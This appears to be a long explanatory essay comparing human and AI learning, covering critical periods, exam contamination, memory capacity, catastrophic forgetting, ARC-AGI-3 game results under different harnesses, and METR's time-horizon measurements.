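The researchers could produce the human pattern artificially. Once a model had learned its first language, they penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for that language. The model then kept more of it and learned English less well.

These results refute the claim that any successful learner must have a critical period. They are only weak evidence that the human critical period is inherited, because brains differ from these models in many other ways. The models also started the second language with a new optimizer, the routine that sets the size of each update. Developers normally make updates smaller towards the end of training, which also reduces flexibility on a schedule, but they can reverse this at any time.

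Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) extended the question to speech in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, training models on roughly 80 to 107 hours of speech to children in each language. Models that started the second language later again tended to do better in it, and longer training on the first language led to more forgetting.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found something closer to human experience. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, as happens to a child adopted abroad. The models' accuracy in the first language fell to the level they would reach by ignoring the sound, but traces of the language remained in the lowest layers, which process sound first. When the researchers trained these models on the first language again, they relearned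 it 14 percent faster than new models learned it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model never trained on that language.

Adopted people also relearn the sounds of their first language unusually fast. Plantinga and colleagues argue that such traces could come from experience alone, since changing the early layers would disrupt all the later layers that depend on them. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, found a similar result for vision. Small networks given images filtered to match a baby's eyesight at each age developed a critical period that was not built into the design.

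Early experience can therefore have lasting effects on a network, most clearly in the layers closest to the input. Training alone can also make a network less flexible. Constantinescu and colleagues cite older simulations in which very small networks learned words less well when the words were introduced late in training. The larger language and speech models described above showed no such effect when training on a second language began late. This suggests that developers can add a language or a subject late, as long as they keep training the model on the old ones.

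### What an exam samples

An exam covers only a small part of a subject. Examiners accept this because no student can read everything, let alone memorise the answer to every possible question. The practical way to prepare for unknown questions is to learn the subject, so a good score on a few questions is evidence that the student knows the rest.

Training on the whole written record weakens this reasoning, because the training text may include the test questions or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. It happens easily, since people post past exam papers, worked solutions and discussions of both on the web.

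Correct exam answers are much weaker evidence of understanding when a model may have read the exam during training. Suppose that someone who understands a subject gets 90 percent of new questions right, and someone who doesn't gets 20 percent. Ten correct answers to new questions are then about 3.4 million times as likely from a student who understands the subject as from one who doesn't. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has read the exam and remembers all the answers. Ten correct answers are then only about 1.35 times as likely with understanding as without it. More questions from the same exam would not help, because they may all have leaked together.

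To check whether a model saw test questions during training, developers can search the training text for long runs of words from the test, but this search may miss a question that was translated or given different numbers. They can also ask the model to recite a question, since models can reproduce some passages word for word. This check is unreliable too, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to quote its source.

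The best remedy for leaked answers is to ask questions that nobody has published. Chandra and colleagues did this in their physics test, and GPT-6 Astra still solved 92 percent of the problems without internet access. Leaked answers cannot plausibly explain that score. The model had probably read many of the papers the problems build on, but a good physicist would have read some of them too.

Even an exam with unpublished questions supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a student. A student learns fractions and algebra before calculus, so an examiner who sees her solve an integral has little need to test her on fractions. A model learns all three in parallel, so its ability to solve an integral doesn't guarantee that it can do fractions. Anyone who relies on a model for the easier task has to test that task separately.

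A person who qualified in law, medicine and physics would have to be an exceptionally fast learner, because each subject takes years. A model can pass exams in all three because its developers included all three in the training text. Its scores are good evidence of broad knowledge but poor evidence of how quickly it could learn a fourth subject from a textbook and a few corrections.

### Libraries and new theorems

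Because large models learn from human writing, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think such a model is a cultural technology that lets people use what others have found out, as writing, printing and libraries do. They think it is a mistake to see it as an individual mind that is growing up. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what school year a model has reached.

In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) explains what AI lacks through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup tale, a traveller promises to make soup from a stone and gets the villagers to supply all the other ingredients. On the cultural-technology view, a language model's ingredients are the text people wrote and the ratings they gave.

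This view explains why a model can know so much without having done anything, and why its knowledge runs out where nobody has written much. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), which Gopnik wrote with Yiu and Kosoy, makes the more testable claim that models imitate well but innovate poorly. In one experiment, the researchers asked children and models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with drawing, but the teapot works because its bottom is round. Children chose the teapot more often than the models of the time did.

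In November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited labour and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, usually in many dimensions. If a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner.

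One solution is a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps it needs grows moderately with the size of the problem and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof passed the proof checker Lean. The simplex method, the classic way of solving linear programming problems, moves from corner to corner, so the disproof means that it cannot be fast from every starting point, whatever rule it uses to choose its path.

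These answers were not in any library, so models can do more than pass on what people already know. The proofs probably combine known techniques to some extent, as most human proofs do. But combining known techniques to settle a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades is innovation in any ordinary sense.

A weaker version of the view is still true. The models learned their mathematics from human writing, and people chose both problems and stated them precisely. However, this doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians, who also learn from books and work on problems others have posed.

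Mathematics is also a favourable case for models. A program can check a proof, so developers can train a model on the results of its own attempts, which gives it information that no person wrote down. The comparison with a library fits pretraining much better than it fits this later training. Outside mathematics, checking an idea often requires an experiment. Much of Gopnik's research is about how young children discover causes by handling things and seeing what happens, and a proof about polyhedra is little evidence that a model can do that. A better test would be to give a model control of a device that nobody has described and see whether it can find out how the device works.

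## Remembering and learning after training

Someone figuring out how an unfamiliar device works has to remember which buttons she has pressed and what each one did. She also has to remember what she found out if she wants to use the device again next month. A released language model can keep such information in its weights, in its context window, or in external notes and files. The closest human counterparts are, respectively, long-term memory, working memory and writing.

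| Where a model keeps information | How the information gets there | How long it lasts | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Until developers train the model further | Long-term memory |
| Context window | The model receives or produces text | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Working memory |
| Notes and files | The model, a user or a program writes them | Until someone deletes them | Writing |

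These matches are loose, mainly because the memory stores are connected differently. In a person, some of what passes through working memory enters long-term memory without the person deciding to remember it. In a released model, nothing in the context window changes the weights. The model can use information from a session later only if the model or someone else wrote it down and a program loads it into a new context window.

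### How much people and models store

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information an adult remembers. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took a memory test. Someone who has read a passage can guess its missing words better than someone who hasn't, and the size of that advantage shows how many bits the reader retained. People kept very roughly two bits for each second of study. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that would come to about 3 × 10⁹ bits before any forgetting. Landauer also made an estimate that allowed for forgetting, and another based on how much people would need to store to do what they can do from memory. His estimates were all around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

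Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi (2019) made a similar estimate for a single language. They added up what an adult speaker of English has to know about its sounds, its grammar, and the form, frequency and meaning of about 40,000 words. The total was about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of it was word meanings, at about 300 bits each, while grammar took about 700 bits altogether. They estimated the figure for meanings by treating each possible meaning as a position in a space and calculating how far learning a word narrows down its position. This figure is the least certain, with a plausible range for all the word meanings together of about half a million to 40 million bits.

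Researchers can measure the capacity of a model more directly. John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the largest with about 20 million weights, on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 10¹² weights, this gives:

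- capacity: 10¹² × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes
- compared with Landauer's adult: 3.6 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 3,600 times as much
- compared with one language: 3.6 × 10¹² ÷ (1.25 × 10⁷) = about 290,000 times as much

The ratio of 3,600 is only suggestive, because it compares a model's maximum capacity with the amount people were found to have retained. Comparing the capacity of both reverses the result. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's brain and found about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each synapse to store 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them could hold between 130 and 1,300 times as much as the model. Landauer knew that the brain could store far more than he estimated, and speculated that the spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly.

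We also can't learn much from tests with words and pictures about how much storage it takes to remember how to ride a bicycle. The largest model in the experiment was about 50,000 times smaller than the one in the calculation. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which would lower the ratio to 2,000. In any case, the ratio measures only the amount stored, so it would be the same for a model that could never learn another fact.

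### Four items and a million tokens

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan (2001) argued that the true number is about four, because people in many earlier experiments had silently repeated the items or combined them into groups. He reviewed experiments that made this difficult, for example by showing coloured squares for a fraction of a second, and found that people usually remembered three to five items. But a single item can contain a lot of information. The letters B-B-C-N-A-S-A are seven items to someone who doesn't recognise them and two to someone who knows the broadcaster and the space agency.

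At the rate Patel assumed for a person's hearing and reading, a context window of a million tokens holds about 23 days of language. Cowan measured what people can keep in mind once the material is out of sight, whereas a model can still consult the text in its context window, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model's working memory is hundreds of thousands of times larger than a person's. A fairer comparison would be with a person who has a desk covered with papers to consult. The model would still have an advantage, since it can draw on every page at once, while the person has to find the right page and read it.

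A model can have a text in its context window and still use it poorly. It can miss a relevant detail in a long document, and its performance may drop somewhat as the window fills. It also has to decide what to do with the text. A chess player who has seen many games groups the pieces on a board into a few familiar formations, but a model that only has the position of each piece in its window has not yet grouped them this way.

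### How people turn practice into skill

The best-known evidence that human memory has separate parts comes from Henry Molaison, who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. The surgeon removed most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life, but he forgot new events within minutes. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he never remembered having tried it before.

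People sometimes compare a released language model with a patient like Molaison. The two are similar in their memory for events, since a model without notes has no record of yesterday's conversation. But Molaison could still improve at a manual skill with practice, while a model with fixed weights is no better at a task after doing it a thousand times in separate sessions.

In a healthy brain, the hippocampus seems to help make new memories permanent. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that it records experiences quickly and then reactivates them, often during sleep, so that the neocortex can learn from them gradually. There is some direct evidence of reactivation in rats, whose hippocampal cells that are active together during exploration tend to be active together again during sleep. On this theory, the brain mixes new memories with old ones because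 quickly learning only the new ones would damage existing knowledge.

### How new training erases old skills

Artificial networks do suffer this damage, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed it in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. As it learned to add two, the network soon lost the sums it had learned before.

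A network with only two weights shows how it happens. Suppose that the network calculates:

output = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2)

1. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, and the output is correct.
2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct output is 0. The network gives 0.5. Training lowers weight 1 to 0 and leaves weight 2 alone, since an input of 0 makes it irrelevant.
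3. The network now gets task B right, but on task A its output is 0.5 instead of 1.

Weights of 0 and 1 would let the network do both tasks. Training that alternated between the tasks would find those weights, but training on task B alone cannot, because it corrects only errors on task B.

Forgetting of this kind can be severe in language models. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a set of new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer. After ordinary training, its score on the old questions fell by 89 percent. When the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, a common way to adapt models with less computation, the score still fell by 71 percent. They then tried a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for other text. This network learned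 the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11 percent.

Developers can also prevent forgetting by mixing old material into the new, which is why the bilingual models that kept getting text in their first language retained it. To do this, they must keep the old material and pay to train on it again. People forget too, but they don't have to review arithmetic while learning Spanish to avoid losing it.

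### What products use instead

Forgetting is one reason developers normally leave a released model's weights fixed. Another is that they want customers to use the same version they tested. If a model learned separately from each customer, the developer would also have to store and check many versions, though small add-ons would make this easier.

Some models do keep learning after their initial training. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, reported in September 2025 that it updates the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accept. This is continual learning in a narrow sense, because the model learns from all users' combined reactions to one kind of output. Some researchers also briefly train a model on the examples in a new puzzle before it answers, a method called test-time training. In the 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1,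 a set of visual puzzles, this method helped raise the best score to 53.5 percent.

Most memory in AI products is text. An assistant can save facts about a user and load them into later conversations, and a coding agent can keep notes about a project in a file. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the software can replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that relies on notes to learn unfamiliar games. It writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and programs it may reuse. The agent can still read these files after its context window is cleared.

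Unlike human memories, notes don't fade, and anyone can read and correct them. They work well for a client's address or the rules of a game, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel illustrated this in 2025 with an imaginary saxophone teacher who allows each student one attempt, sends the student away and gives written advice to the next. The advice may become excellent, but no student gets to practise.

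A developer can turn notes into lasting knowledge by training a model to give the same answers without the notes as it gave with them. But this is another round of training, so it can also make the model forget things it learned earlier.

### An unfamiliar game with no instructions

One response to the complaint that models don't learn on the job is that the fair counterpart of quick human learning is in-context learning, which needs only a few examples. Amodei gives a cautious version of this answer, describing in-context learning as something between long-term and short-term human learning. A good test would give people and models something new to learn and measure how much experience each needs.

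ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. It is a collection of 135 simple video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

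The designers tried to keep earlier learning from giving players an advantage. The games use only basic notions such as objects, gravity, symmetry and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys, and the designers avoided resemblances to existing games. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random play must solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the designers set a looser limit for the first level. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 others and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

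About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes for a series of games and earned a fixed fee, plus $5 for each game they completed. A game qualified only if at least two people finished it on their first try. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The foundation previously used the second-best player's number, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky choice could set the baseline under that method.

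This baseline is higher than the median for all players would be, because it leaves out people who got stuck on a level. On the public games, players finished all levels in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. When the foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

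If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. A limit on each level's score prevents an unusually short solution from making up for many failures. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent.

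### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. With five-level games, a model could get that score by matching people on the first level of about one game in 13 and failing every other level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of two slightly later models and shows what went wrong. The models often noticed what a key did without working out how it helped. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Success could mislead them too. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push and match shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

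Part of the trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol lost most of its earlier thinking and some of its earlier experience while trying to learn a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its moves and brief comments. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 pictures of 4,096 cells each at one character per cell.

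OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the test.

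The foundation then began to test models in both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, while a "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's developer built. The table below gives scores on the semi-private games. For models released after GPT-6 Astra, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the provider-adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

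| Model (2026) | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the like-for-like increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, a very large improvement in under two months. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, but those figures come from different harnesses.

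ARC Prize's analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows how much difference memory makes. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the developer's features and with reasoning set to "none", but 62.7 percent with the standard harness and reasoning set to the maximum. Thinking carefully about each move was evidently less useful when the model could not keep the results.

Astra also needed less experience than people. With its memory features on, it beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions on average. Models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, generally played about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected them to need many more actions than people even when they eventually won.

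The notes Astra kept under the standard harness help explain this. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps of unfinished plans in a compressed notation it invented as it went along. One short line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. In Cowan's terms, the model had turned thousands of coloured cells into a few items.

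A well-designed harness can do some of this work for a weaker model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened and use it to plan. They scored 99 percent on the public games without changing any weights, using Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 for the games on which Opus did badly. Frieder's agent scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model compressed to run on a single graphics card.

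Such results don't always carry over to other games. In an early test by the foundation, a harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of a different game, but left it at 0 on another. When people build a strategy into the harness, they have done some of the learning for the model. This is less of a concern for general features such as compaction, which developers also use in ordinary products.

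### Whether in-context learning is a fair counterpart

A model with fixed weights can now largely learn an unfamiliar game that people can learn in 20 minutes. It can discover the rules and goal from its own experiments, in fewer moves than the typical person who succeeds. This result is evidence against the claim that models need thousands of attempts to learn anything new.

Counting only actions favors the models somewhat, because it leaves out all the thinking between moves. The human testers had 90 minutes, no notepad, and $5 to gain from each completed game, so they had good reason to press keys quickly and see what happened. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, or $340 a game, while a person cost about $13 a game before bonuses. The result still stands, because the question was how much experience a learner needs, but people would probably have needed fewer actions too if they could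 have thought for as long as they liked and written everything down.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard code for turning numbers into colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could help. Still, if a model played many generated games in training, some of its apparent quickness comes from prior experience, as it does for people who recognise a ladder.

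A model can do well on static puzzles and still do badly at interactive games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November 2026, at 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few finished examples, but at only 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. The harness may explain part of the difference, but a player of these games also has to decide which experiments to try and remember how they turned out, and some models that are good at finding rules apparently cannot yet do this.

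In-context learning is a much weaker version of the learning people do over months. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and everything worth knowing about one of them fits on a page of notes. In her first year, a new lawyer learns some things that would fit in notes like these, such as which judge insists on paper copies. She also gets faster at reading contracts and better at sensing which clause will cause trouble, and she could not write most of that down for her successor.

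ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to measure retention over weeks. Human testers played each game once, and nobody asked them back to check what they remembered. They would presumably have remembered some of the rules, and perhaps become a little better at such games. GPT-6 Astra's weights were the same after its last game as before its first, so any lasting benefit would have to come from its saved notes or from OpenAI's next round of training.

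## Endurance, speed and long tasks

Because a released model's weights are fixed, a day's work neither tires it nor teaches it anything lasting. Mistakes still limit how long it can work usefully on one problem, since a longer task gives any worker more chances to go wrong.

### How quickly people tire

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signs of submarines late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later one. Volunteers who rested every other half hour kept their accuracy.

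People also seem to have a daily limit on demanding practice. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and colleagues published a study of student violinists in Berlin who kept diaries. The best students practised alone for about three and a half hours a day and napped more than the weaker ones. The researchers concluded that people can sustain such practice for about four hours a day. However, the diaries record how much the violinists chose to practise, and nobody tested what would have happened if they had practised longer.

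Losing sleep makes people less attentive. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited some volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, these volunteers did about as badly on an attention test as people who had stayed awake for a whole night, and most didn't realise how much worse they had become.

A model instance has no counterpart to this. How long it has been running does not affect how it calculates the next token. An operator can pause it for a week and resume from the same text with no loss or benefit.

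An AI model also writes quickly. At 80 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model, it writes 3,600 words a minute, about 14 times as fast as a person reads. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go.

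### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent has a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step of a task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. It has a 50 percent chance of getting through 69 steps and an 80 percent chance of getting through 22. The second number is about a third of the first, and this ratio is the same for any constant failure rate:

ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32

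A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If a model has a horizon of ten hours at 50 percent success, a constant failure rate gives these horizons at higher rates:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that much of METR's data can be explained by a simple model in which an agent's success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. One would expect this if a long task consists of many smaller ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

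On long tasks, the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly than it would with a constant failure rate. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. If the agent with a 1 percent error rate caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37 to 90 percent. Another possible explanation is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, could not rule out this bias without more data.

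A constant failure rate is also only a rough description of models. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR first measured GPT-5 at 50 percent success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80 percent on tasks of 25 minutes. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5 would have reached 80 percent on tasks of 44 minutes.

Repeated attempts at the same task help explain the difference. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same failure rate, all six attempts would have the same outcome for at most about 7 percent of these tasks, not two thirds. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from tasks it could not do, and trying again would not have helped.

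### Drift over a long context

The chance of failure can also rise during a task as the context window fills. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76 percent of questions correctly when that document came first and 54 percent when it was in the middle, compared with 56 percent when it had no documents.

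The design of a transformer suggests one reason why models can struggle with long texts. When the network processes a token, it divides a fixed amount of weight among the tokens in its context window. If the relevant token gets 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one, it receives half of the total among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only about 0.1 percent among a million. Models can learn to favour relevant tokens much more strongly, and recent ones find single facts in long documents far better than GPT-3.5 did. Combining information from many parts of a long text remains harder.

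An agent's own mistakes can also mislead it. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, using a list that gave the value of each word. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but many models became less accurate as they went on. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

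This drift looks like fatigue, but the model needs a shorter or cleaner context rather than rest. Software can provide one by summarizing the existing context (compaction), as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The summary may, however, omit something the agent needs later or preserve a false belief.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

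chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)ᵏ)

The larger k is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a k of about 0.81. For a task ten times as long as its 50 percent horizon, this curve gives a 13 percent chance of success, while a constant failure rate gives 0.1 percent. Extrapolations to very long tasks therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve.

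The table gives some of METR's results. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November update.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Uncertainty range |
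|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week | |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Faisal reports that it has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week.

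The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because many people could share them. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes another fault.

### Doubts about the horizons

The horizon measured for any one model is much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's rose by 55 percent when METR revised its tasks, although the model had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult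 to measure.

ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the models' time horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

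The time-horizon scale has a clearer unit than school years do, but a tenfold increase doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

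METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't imply that AI can automate jobs, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR's testers were new to each task, so they resembled freelancers more than employees who know a project well. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work.

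METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

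OpenAI's two results look odd together but are compatible. Agents complete nearly half of tasks that take a person around three hours, yet they reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate over time, the 80 percent horizon would be closer to an hour. In real work, a short task may fail because nobody told the agent something it needed or because the task was impossible, and making such a task shorter doesn't help much. Naam's factor of 133 shows how badly METR's horizons can mislead someone deciding what to delegate, but it compares an extrapolation with real work, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

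### What more time and money buy

METR found in 2024 that human experts benefited more from extra time than AI agents did, even though agents don't tire. It tested both on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. Given two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. People used the extra time to build on what they had learned, while agents often got stuck.

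Agents can now keep making progress for much longer. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people begin to get more improvement for the money than an agent does. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

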